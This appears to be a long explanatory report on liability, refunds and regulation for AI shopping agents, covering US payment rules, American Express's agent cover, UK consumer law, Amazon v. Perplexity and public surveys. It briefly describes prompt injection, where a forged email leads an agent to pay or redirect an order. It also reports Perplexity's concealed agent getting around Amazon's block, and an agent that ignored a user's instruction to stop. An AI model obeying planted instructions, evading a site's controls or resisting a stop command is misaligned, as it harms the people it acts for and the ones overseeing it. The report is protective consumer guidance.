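Suppose the shop takes back $300 of unopened tins and packets but refuses $180 of fresh food. The table shows what might happen to that $180. The last column assumes that the card company has promised to cover agent errors and that its automatic check failed to stop the payment.

| | Debit card | Credit card | Card with an intent record and cover for agent errors |
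|---|---|---|---|
| Is the payment unauthorised because it exceeded $80? | Probably not | Probably not | The cover doesn't depend on this |
| What can the parents show? | That the agent broke their limit | That they refused the goods, or that the goods weren't what they agreed to | That the approved record says $80 and the receipt says $480 |
| Where is the money during the dispute? | It has left their account | They can withhold the disputed amount | That depends on the card company's terms |
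| Who probably bears the $180? | The household | The household, or the shop if the dispute succeeds | The card company |

The debit card result could be better than the table shows. The Consumer Bankers Association says the major card networks voluntarily give cardholders more protection than federal law requires, including extra rights to reverse a payment. Paying from the separate low-balance account would have been better still, because the bank would have refused the payment.

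Keeping the food can weaken the parents' case under any of these arrangements. If they eat the extra chicken, they have benefited from the order, and both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised only if the consumer got no benefit from it.

### When someone has hijacked the agent

The parents have much better protection if a criminal caused the payment. According to the CFPB, if a hacker steals account details that a consumer shared with a business, the hacker's payments are unauthorised, and the bank can't make the consumer bear more of the loss for being careless. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that consumers keep this protection even if a fraudster tricks them into handing over their card details. A parent who connected a card to a fake grocery assistant should therefore be able to get most of the money back.

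Prompt injection is harder to classify. A criminal who plants instructions in an email may never obtain the card details, because the agent makes the payment with a card that the parents willingly gave it. Regulation E's comment on fraud covers a person who "obtained the access device" by fraud, which doesn't quite describe this. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud, which fits much better. A family whose agent obeyed a forged email would therefore have a clearer claim if the agent had used a credit card.

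American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud rather than agent error, according to Musat (2026), who interviewed the company for The Paypers. The distinction is sensible, but the two can look identical on a receipt. If an agent sends a family's $80 grocery order to the wrong address, it may have misread a genuine message or obeyed a forged one. The family would prefer to call it fraud, while a bank might prefer to call it a mistake. The agent's log and the original message may be the only way to tell which happened, so the family has good reason to keep any suspicious email.

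### What American Express has promised

In April 2026, American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to cover the losses that federal rules usually leave with the cardholder when an agent makes a mistake. The company says only that it will protect eligible customers "in the future". ABC Money found the same wording on the company's website in October, with the full terms still unpublished.

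The preliminary terms from American Express set several conditions:

- The customer has a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
- The agent sends American Express an intent record that the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that record.
- The customer has started a return with the shop, where a return is possible.

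A successful claim would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the customer had to pay because of the error. But in spring 2026 the company's website listed the specifications for registering agents as still under development, so customers couldn't yet check whether their agent qualified.

The cover depends on whether the purchase matches the record, which may differ from what the customer meant. A $480 order would qualify if the recorded limit was $80. An order for ordinary milk wouldn't qualify if the record allowed both kinds of milk. If software had mistakenly drafted an $800 limit and a parent had approved it without noticing, the $480 order would match the record and the claim would probably fail. Claims over requests for "the best" of something may also fail.

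The spending control should block most orders over $80, so the promise would be most useful for errors that the control misses but the record proves, such as ordering shoes in the wrong size.

American Express told Musat that it would also protect shops from chargebacks when the agent was at fault, and so would bear the loss itself. Luke Gebb, the company's head of global innovation, said it was adding to the existing liability rules, not replacing them. Customers would keep their ordinary dispute rights, but the company reserves the right to change its own terms at any time. Gebb suggested to Fortune in April that agents had made few transactions, which leaves the company with little experience on which to base a price for the cover.

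### The position in Britain

Downes says in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, a guide from the consumer organisation Which?, that fully autonomous agents aren't readily available in the UK. She attributes this largely to payment rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale. A general permission given three weeks earlier doesn't seem to meet that requirement.

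A British version of the grocery agent would probably fill the basket and ask a parent to pay. The parent would see the $480 total before paying, which is a real advantage. But a tired parent might approve it anyway, and it would then be hard to argue that they hadn't consented.

The rules on refunds are also unclear. Section 75, which protects credit card purchases, covers items that cost between £100 and £30,000, so it seldom applies to groceries, even in a very large order. Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether Section 75 or chargeback would apply to purchases made within an AI platform or after an AI recommendation.

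Responsibility is clearer when the retailer supplies the agent. The CMA holds a retailer responsible if its agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. This would help a household whose shop-supplied agent gave false prices, but not necessarily one whose independent agent ordered too many tomatoes.

Laurence Booth of Trust Payments told ABC Money that UK payment and dispute rules largely assume a person makes and authorises the purchase. He wants card companies and merchants to agree on a common way to record what the customer asked for. His company processes payments for merchants, who would benefit from having that record.

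### Should providers pay for their agents' mistakes?

There is a good case for making providers pay for agents' mistakes. The provider can inspect an agent's software and a family can't, and correcting one fault may prevent the same mistake in thousands of households. A provider that must pay for mistakes has more reason to look for them. Clear limits on users' losses might also encourage people to use agents. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, the law behind Regulation E, with giving consumers the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

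Customers would pay for at least some of this through higher prices. With the invented figures used earlier, the grocery agent causes an average loss of $6.24 over three months. If each claim also cost the provider $10 to investigate, the total would rise to about $8.84, or roughly $3 a month. Many families would accept that. The non-refundable holiday has an expected loss of $40 per booking, so a provider might charge extra for it, insist on approval or refuse to book it. A small developer might leave the market because it couldn't survive a fault that affected all its customers on the same day.

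Full compensation could also make users less careful. Parents who expected a full refund would have little reason to check receipts, so a small mistake could repeat every week until January. Regulation E deals with a similar problem after a card theft by increasing the consumer's share of the loss if they report it late. Under a similar rule for agents, the parents might bear the first $50 of the $480 order if they reported it within two business days of discovering it, and more if they waited. The provider would avoid the cost of investigating small mistakes, and the parents would still have a reason to check receipts.

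The provider's liability would also need a clear trigger. Making providers pay seems fair when an agent breaks a limit that the user has set and the software has recorded, but much less fair when a family just disliked the olive oil. Cases like the wrong milk, where a sensible human shopper would have known what the parent meant, are harder to decide. A duty of loyalty wouldn't settle them, since an agent can act loyally and still misunderstand the request.

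The Consumer Bankers Association expects no immediate change in federal law and suggests that the industry consider private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Its members would prefer not to bear these losses themselves, but private rules could arrive sooner than legislation. However, companies can change private rules, whereas consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by contract, according to the CFPB.

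The association also warns that agents may send payments through new systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), because the fees are lower. These systems may lack the card networks' protections. Banks compete with these systems, so the warning also serves the banks' interests. The household can easily avoid the risk by adding "pay only with our named credit card" to the agent's rules.

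### What to do after a wrong purchase

The parents should act in roughly this order:

| Step | What to do | Evidence it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause the agent, but don't delete it or edit its rules | The permission as it stood when the agent placed the order |
| 2 | Save the original request, the settings, the agent's log, any intent record and the messages it had read | What the parents authorised, and whether planted text caused the order |
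| 3 | Ask the shop in writing to cancel. If it is too late, refuse the delivery or return the goods unused | Prompt notice of the error, and proof that the family didn't benefit |
| 4 | Tell the bank or card company that the agent may no longer pay, and ask for a reference number | The date after which the agent's payments are no longer authorised |
| 5 | Send the bank or card company a written dispute with copies of the records | A claim made within the time limit |
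| 6 | Claim any remaining loss from the agent's provider, and ask it to keep its own logs | The provider's record of what the agent understood |

If there is any sign of a hijack, the fourth step should come first, since a criminal may try another payment within minutes.

Otherwise it makes sense to start with the shop, as the CFPB's *How can I get a refund on a product or service* recommends. NerdWallet's *Ordered by Mistake?* points out that the shop may be the only route when the buyer made the mistake. The parents don't have to wait for the shop's answer before sending the card company a billing-error notice. The FTC says the notice is due within 60 days after the company sent the first statement showing the charge, and notes that credit cards have stronger legal protection than debit cards.

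The dispute should say that the agent had an $80 limit and spent $480. Calling it theft would be dishonest and probably wouldn't work. The official comments to Regulation Z suggest that card companies compare a disputed purchase with the customer's past shopping and check where the goods went. Here they would find that the order came from the family's usual shop and went to the family's home.

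## What websites, firms and regulators require

A shop may object to an order simply because a program placed it. The grocery household has decided what its agent may do at two shops without asking whether either shop accepts agents. American courts have only begun to decide whether a shop can refuse agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to the National Law Review, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The browser on the user's computer, not Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon's servers directly, as it would if the user were clicking.

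Software usually sends a website a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the program asking for a page. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the Assistant, so Amazon couldn't use the label to block it. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

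Amazon relied on both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar California law. The federal law is mainly criminal, but it also lets victims sue someone who accesses their computers without authorisation.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" of a violation and, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. She relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures kept collecting Facebook data for its users after Facebook had told it to stop. The users' permission wasn't enough to protect the company. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it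 on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as covering people and organisations. They described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it couldn't be the one accessing Amazon. They found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon either, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, which left the user as the one who had. The court reached the same result under the California law.

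The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading, a customer who merely asked an assistant to buy socks might be charged with conspiracy or with aiding a crime. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which gave the judges another reason to read this one narrowly.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and possibly destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a young technology.

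On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim might avoid the August ruling, since an employee isn't a customer using a tool. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

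### What a website can still do

The August ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter websites. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in one statute, on the facts before them, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

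On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, an agent that connects to a user's email, calendar and shopping services. Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that those conditions bind the shopper and not Meta, although Amazon's complaints were all about Meta's conduct. A household can therefore break a contract because of how its agent's maker designed the software. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves users if they are the ones accessing the site. He worries that people could run into serious legal trouble just by failing to check each site's terms.

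Websites also use robots.txt, a public file in which they ask named programs to stay out of some or all pages. Programs can ignore these requests. On 22 September, Amazon's file had 101 such entries, and 100 of them asked the program to stay out of the whole site. None named Muse, because Meta hadn't published a label for it.

| Method | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The customer who accepted them | The customer may not control how the agent behaves |
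| robots.txt | Programs whose makers choose to obey it | It can't name a program that has no label, and can't stop any program |
| Technical block | The agent, and sometimes real customers | An agent that resembles a customer is hard to detect |
| Anti-hacking law | Whoever legally "accesses" the site | With an agent like Comet, that is probably the user |

The last row could change for agents that run on a provider's machines. According to the National Law Review, courts are likely to look closely at cases where a provider's own machines contact the website, where the provider controls the login, or where an agent acts without a specific instruction from its user. An agent with standing authority may fit two of these descriptions, because it often runs on a provider's servers and decides when to place an order. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports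 that Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with its own browser. If that machine is Meta's, Meta would find it harder to argue that only the shopper accessed Amazon's site.

Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. Amazon could similarly lose its hacking claim but win on another.

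A shop may block the grocery household's agent partway through the three months. Muse's users saw a notice on their screens, but a family whose agent orders overnight might not learn of the block until the groceries fail to arrive. The parents should read both shops' terms before connecting the agent, and ask for an alert whenever it can't place an order.

### Should an agent have to identify itself?

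Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests to the site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which normally have restaurants' consent. It thinks an agent's maker should likewise operate openly and accept a shop's decision not to take part.

Security is the more persuasive part of Amazon's case. An undeclared agent can open account pages and order histories while appearing to be the customer. Amazon (2025) complained to Perplexity that hiding Comet's identity made such risks harder to manage, and that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. Perplexity says users' credentials stay on their own computers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That answers only part of the complaint, because the Assistant also sends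 screenshots to Perplexity, and these could show a customer's address or past orders.

Amazon and Meta similarly address different issues with Muse, so both of their claims could be true. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store credentials. Meta says Muse can't see them because they are kept in secure storage, which the agent can use without viewing them.

Perplexity argues that people have a right to choose their own assistant and that Amazon is protecting its advertising. It says agents "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. That motive is plausible, since Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025. Being able to recognise every agent would also let a shop block all agents except its own.

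However, Amazon partly follows its own rule. Its Buy for Me feature identifies itself when it shops on other companies' sites, and The Paypers notes that brands can opt out. But a brand that has never heard of the feature can't opt out, so Amazon asks other companies' agents for more deference than it shows small shops. By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform.

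Some civil liberties groups supported Perplexity's reading of the hacking laws for other reasons. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, told the court that users access the site themselves because they operate the browser. The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in a joint brief that Amazon's reading would discourage journalism and research in the public interest, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Requiring agents to identify themselves raises a similar problem, because a researcher who wants to know whether a shop charges agents more than people has to send an agent that looks like a person.

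On balance, an agent that spends money should identify itself. A shop can enforce the household's limits only if it knows that an agent is ordering. Both sides would also have a better record if they had a dispute. But requiring agents to identify themselves would work far better if the rules also limited how shops use the information. For example, shops could be banned from refusing a rival's agent while admitting an equally safe one of their own. Without such a limit, makers of independent agents have a strong reason to keep hiding them.

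### Firms that use agents with their customers

A shop that objects to its customers' agents may well use its own agents to answer questions or decide refunds. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a guide for British businesses, treats such an agent much like a member of staff, so the business is responsible for what the agent does, whoever supplied it.

The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't check that its supplier has trained the agent properly, so a firm can't rely on the supplier's reputation alone. The firm would be wise to negotiate a contract that lets it test the agent and obtain its records, since it will need to do both if a customer complains.

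The guide is not itself law, but the consumer law it explains is binding. The CMA can enforce that law directly, and RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* gives the full ceiling on fines:

maximum fine = the larger of £300,000 and 10% of worldwide turnover

The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of a firm's turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of £3 million. A firm with sales of £1 billion could face a fine of up to £100 million, while one with sales of £1 million could in theory face a fine of up to 30% of its turnover. The CMA may also be able to make a firm compensate its customers.

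The CMA asks firms to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions. It also asks firms to test an agent before using it, check its work regularly and correct problems quickly. In one of its examples, an agent that handles refunds repeatedly fails to apply the firm's extended returns policy and so refuses refunds to customers who qualify.

A short calculation shows why regular checks matter. Suppose the agent decides 500 refund requests a day and wrongly refuses 4% of them. That is 20 customers a day, or 140 by the time of a weekly review. If a reviewer reads 10 decisions chosen at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

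1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

With 50 decisions, it rises to about 87%. The reviewer also has to recognise the error. The CMA wants a person "actively checking" agents' decisions, and a firm could test its reviewer by planting errors in some of them.

The CMA expects the provider of a service that searches for the cheapest deals to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. This is the example closest to the grocery household's agent.

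### Contesting a decision and changing provider

Correcting the refund agent helps future customers, but those it has already refused need a way to challenge the decision. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) considers this problem. It is a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the CMA and the UK regulators for data protection, financial services and communications. The paper doesn't set policy, but all four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents.

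The DRCF warns that customers may struggle to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund or share their data with a third party. Such decisions are harder to contest when several agents contribute to them. Suppose a delivery company's agent wrongly reports that a parcel arrived undamaged, and the shop's agent refuses a refund because of that report. The shop's log will show that its agent applied the policy correctly, because the error is in the delivery company's records. The DRCF suggests mapping such systems and perhaps using other software to make them more transparent. It would help the customer more if the shop had to name the fact that decided the case and let a person reconsider it.

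The DRCF also wants clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. For example, a grocer could let its agent grant small refunds alone but require staff to review any decision to refuse a refund of more than £50. A small refund granted by mistake costs the shop little and is unlikely to upset the customer.

The DRCF sees a potentially significant risk of lock-in, where customers who are unhappy with an agent's provider find it hard to leave. It also sees signs of new standards that would let users move their data and let different agents work together. These might let the grocery household take its list of acceptable yoghurts to another provider. If voluntary standards fail, the CMA can designate a very large technology firm as having "strategic market status" and impose requirements on it, but this power wouldn't address lock-in at a small provider.

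### Consent, access and accountability in three countries

Moving an agent's memory from one company to another also moves personal data. Spain and the Netherlands apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. Both versions require an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, use no more than it needs and be able to show that it complies.

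Consent is one possible legal basis, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. But a family can consent only for itself, so if an aunt writes to the mailbox about her operation, the agent's provider needs another justification for processing her medical details. The provider can avoid much of this difficulty by never opening her message, which is another benefit of the household's narrow rule about mail.

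Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published detailed guidance for organisations on agentic AI in February 2026, with particular attention to what an agent can access and keep in memory. Its Dutch counterpart, the AP, warned people and organisations the same month to keep OpenClaw and similar experimental agents off systems that hold sensitive data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has mostly explored future uses and risks so far. The DRCF summarises the ICO's rules as requiring traceable logs and meaningful human involvement.

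| | Spain | Netherlands | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The GDPR's rules apply | The same | Similar rules under the UK's own version |
| An agent's access to data | Control what it can reach and remember | Keep experimental agents away from sensitive data | Use only the data the task needs |
| Accountability | The organisation remains responsible | The organisation remains responsible | The same, with traceable logs and human involvement |

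The differences are mainly in emphasis. A small firm would probably find the Dutch advice easiest to follow, because it can keep the agent off the computer that holds the payroll. A hospital that has decided to use agents needs the more detailed Spanish approach.

Everyone has a right to ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. That should include facts stored in an agent's memory, such as a note that a child can't digest ordinary milk. The organisation can't answer such a request properly unless it knows what is in that memory.

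A privacy setting is weak evidence of privacy unless someone has tested it. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a proposed US class action in which users allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history. Page addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. No court has ruled on the allegation. A firm that gives its staff an agent could check for this fault itself by recording what the software sends with the setting on and off.

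### Official standards and rules that name agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one of the most direct official frameworks, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and give users the information they need to act responsibly.

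The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and sought comments on a paper about identifying agents and authorising what they do. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but they can become hard to avoid once government contracts or large customers require them.

Binding consumer rules seldom mention AI agents by name. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act refers to "electronic agents", but it was written in the 1990s with much simpler software in mind. The EU's AI Act covers agents as AI systems but doesn't give them their own category. General rules against misleading customers still apply.

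| Rule or document | Status | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit's August ruling | Binding, but narrow | With an agent like Comet, the user is the one accessing the site |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Binding in states that have adopted it | Programs can make contracts |
| UK consumer law | Binding | A firm must treat customers fairly whether it uses people or software |
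| CMA guide | Guidance | How to meet that duty when using agents |
| GDPR and the UK version | Binding | Limits on the use of personal data |
| AEPD guidance and AP warning | Guidance | How to control agents' access to data |
| DRCF paper | Discussion only | Possible problems and responses |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Limits, accountability and controls for organisations |
| NIST's work on agents | Proposal | Possible future standards for security and identity |
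| Duty of loyalty for agents' providers | Proposal | Providers would have to put users' interests first |

### What an organisation should be able to show

No single document in the table gives an organisation a complete list of records to keep. Taken together, they support a short entry for each agent, with six items. The example is an invented British grocer whose agent decides refund requests:

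| Item | The grocer's entry | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service | The CMA's position that the firm answers for its agent | Guidance on binding law |
| Purpose | Decide refund requests for groceries | The data protection rule that firms collect data for a specified purpose | Binding |
| Access | Order records and refunds up to £50, with no access to marketing data | The rule that firms use only the data they need | Binding |
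| Log | Each request, the facts and policy applied, the decision and any change by staff | The duty to demonstrate compliance, and the ICO's rules as the DRCF describes them | Binding, though the form of the log depends on the case |
| Stop procedure | The duty manager disables the agent's access, and staff take over its requests | The CMA's advice to correct problems quickly | Guidance |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model | The CMA's advice to check performance regularly | Guidance |

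The owner should be a named person with the power to switch the agent off. The CMA makes the business responsible but doesn't tell it to name anyone. If the technology team thinks customer service is reading the refund decisions, and customer service thinks the supplier is, nobody may be reading them.

The stop procedure has the weakest support of the six. The CMA's guide suggests refining an agent's prompts or workflow when something goes wrong, which takes time, and doesn't mention an emergency stop. The EU's AI Act requires that the people in charge of high-risk systems be able to interrupt them, but an agent that refunds groceries would rarely count as high-risk. A firm should have a stop procedure anyway. Summer Yue couldn't stop her agent by telling it to, so the procedure should revoke an agent's credentials.

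Stopping the agent also leaves unfinished work. If the grocer disables it at noon, some customers will still be waiting for refunds they were promised, and staff must be able to identify them from the log. The grocer could practise a shutdown on a quiet morning. It could also pick one refund refused in the previous month and ask the owner to explain the refusal using only the log. If the owner can't, a customer who challenges the decision is unlikely to get a proper answer.

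## How far public understanding lags behind deployment

A customer can challenge an agent's decision only after learning that an agent made it. Similarly, households won't restrict access they don't know they have given their own agents. Companies surveyed the public about agents many times in 2026, but the results are hard to compare because "understanding agents" can mean at least four things: having heard of them, using them, knowing what they can access, and knowing who covers the loss when they make a mistake. One parent may use a shopping agent without realising that it can read emails from the airline, while another may know exactly what it can read and still expect the bank to refund a mistaken $480 order.

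| Kind of understanding | What surveys have measured | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of agents | How much people have heard about AI and chatbots | How much they have heard about agents |
| Using an agent | Purchases and other uses, under differing definitions | How many people have given an agent standing authority |
| Knowing what it can access | What people would share, and how confident they feel | Whether they could say what an agent can reach |
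| Knowing who pays for its errors | Who people think should pay | Whether they know who does |

### The first kind of AI that comes to mind

From 17 to 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), less than 0.5% gave answers in the category "AI agents and agentic AI", which is fewer than about 26 people in a sample of this size.

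Pew asked only for the first thing that came to mind, so anything less familiar than a chatbot had little chance of appearing. The low result for agents therefore doesn't show that almost no Americans have heard of them. Driverless cars also got an asterisk. Only 2% of people named virtual assistants, though 35% had a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, and 3% named search engines, though 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. Pew also counted brand names as chatbots, so someone who uses ChatGPT to buy concert tickets may well be among the 29% who named chatbots.

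The answers show that in early 2026 people most commonly pictured AI as a chatbot. That could mislead them when they start using an agent, because a chatbot's bad advice about groceries does no harm until somebody follows it, while an agent may already have placed the order.

### How quickly people heard about chatbots

The questions Pew has published from its February 2026 survey don't include one on how much people had heard about agents, although it has held some questions back. Its results on chatbots give a rough yardstick. In August 2024, 28% of adults had heard "a lot" about chatbots and 28% had heard nothing at all. By February 2026, about 39 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 44% had heard a lot and 13% had heard nothing.

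Chatbot use rose at a similar rate. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Since only 44% have heard a lot about chatbots, at least 5% of adults must use them without having heard a lot about them.

It is tempting to draw the same line for agents, but nobody knows where to start it. Counting 39 months from Amazon's introduction of Buy for Me in April 2025 gives July 2028, while counting from Meta's launch of Muse in September 2026 gives December 2029. The line may not be straight either. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI in general climbed from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, but it was only 48% eight months later. (Pew had by then dropped a short explanation of AI from the question, which may have affected the last figure.)

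People may also learn about agents differently from chatbots, because anyone can try a chatbot by typing a question, but trying an agent means giving it access to something. Companies can also add agents to services people already use, and some customers won't notice. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports research by the advisory firm Gartner in which 72% of consumers said generative AI appeared in their internet and app use whether they had asked for it or not. On the other hand, half the adult population already uses chatbots, and one well-publicized accident could make agents widely known within a week.

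### Where agents are actually at work

Programmers have adopted agents much faster than shoppers have. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for no more than a few percent, as The Decoder reported from the company's autonomy study. These figures cover one company and count actions instead of people, and a single coding session can include many actions. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

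Large companies are also expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%.

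A company can be "scaling" agents while most of its staff never encounter one. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that only 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the highest figure for any department, and 3% in manufacturing. More than 650 of the respondents were top executives, who may overstate their own company's progress. The growth in agent use still matters for the public, because a firm's customers may deal with its agent without knowing it. A survey that asks people only whether they use agents would miss these customers.

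Shopping has moved more slowly, though reports on the November sales could suggest otherwise. OpenAI began withdrawing Instant Checkout from ChatGPT in March 2026. According to Adobe, visitors who reached US shops through AI services on Cyber Monday bought at a rate 72% higher than other visitors. Shopify counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports both figures.

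Neither figure shows how often an agent bought anything. Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI service, and it doesn't say what share of all visits they make up, as Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out. Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found that visitors from AI services made a purchase in 3.01% of visits in the five days before Cyber Monday, compared with 3.82% for the average visitor. etailment adds that automated shopping agents have placed far fewer orders than people so far.

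The business software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide during Cyber Week, or 21% of the total. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) notes that the estimate relies partly on market assumptions. An AI tool could influence a sale just by recommending a product that the customer then buys in the usual way.

### Counting the people who use one

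Surveys give very different numbers of users, depending on what they count. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, while NMI surveyed 1,000 US adults. Salesforce surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, according to *Salesforce* (2026), an article in the Greek publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The fraud prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults in October, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*.

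| Survey | What counted as use | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| EY | An agent bought products for them | 10% |
| NMI | They used AI to complete a transaction | 11% |
| Salesforce | They let AI make purchases for them | 8% |
| SEON | They use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task | 68% |

SEON's figure is out of line with the others. In Pew's survey eight months earlier, only 34% of adults used even a chatbot several times a week or more. Some of the difference may come from growth in use and from SEON's online sample, but the most likely explanation is that many of SEON's respondents count chatbots as agents. If so, their other answers about "agents" may also be about chatbots.

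The first three surveys agree surprisingly well, but their figures don't measure standing authority. A person who presses "buy" inside a chat window has completed a transaction using AI, but has approved that purchase individually. In NMI's survey, only 3% described AI as a personal shopper that manages every stage. A closer measure is EY's finding that 11% let AI automatically refill shopping carts or manage banking tasks, though some of them may have been thinking of an ordinary subscription. EY also reports that 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention, but it lists self-driving taxis among its examples of autonomous AI, so that figure is weak evidence of how many people let AI act on its own with their mailboxes or credit cards.

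Answers about willingness depend even more on wording. In an Accenture survey of more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase. Yet only 9% would let it complete transactions without their approval, according to TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*. A larger share, 32%, would let it make the final choice before payment within preset limits, which is closer to the grocery household's arrangement.

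People can also be interested in agents without being willing to let them act alone. PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* described to 2,299 US adults an assistant that works continuously and acts before anyone asks, and most were at least somewhat interested. But PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* found that only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own.

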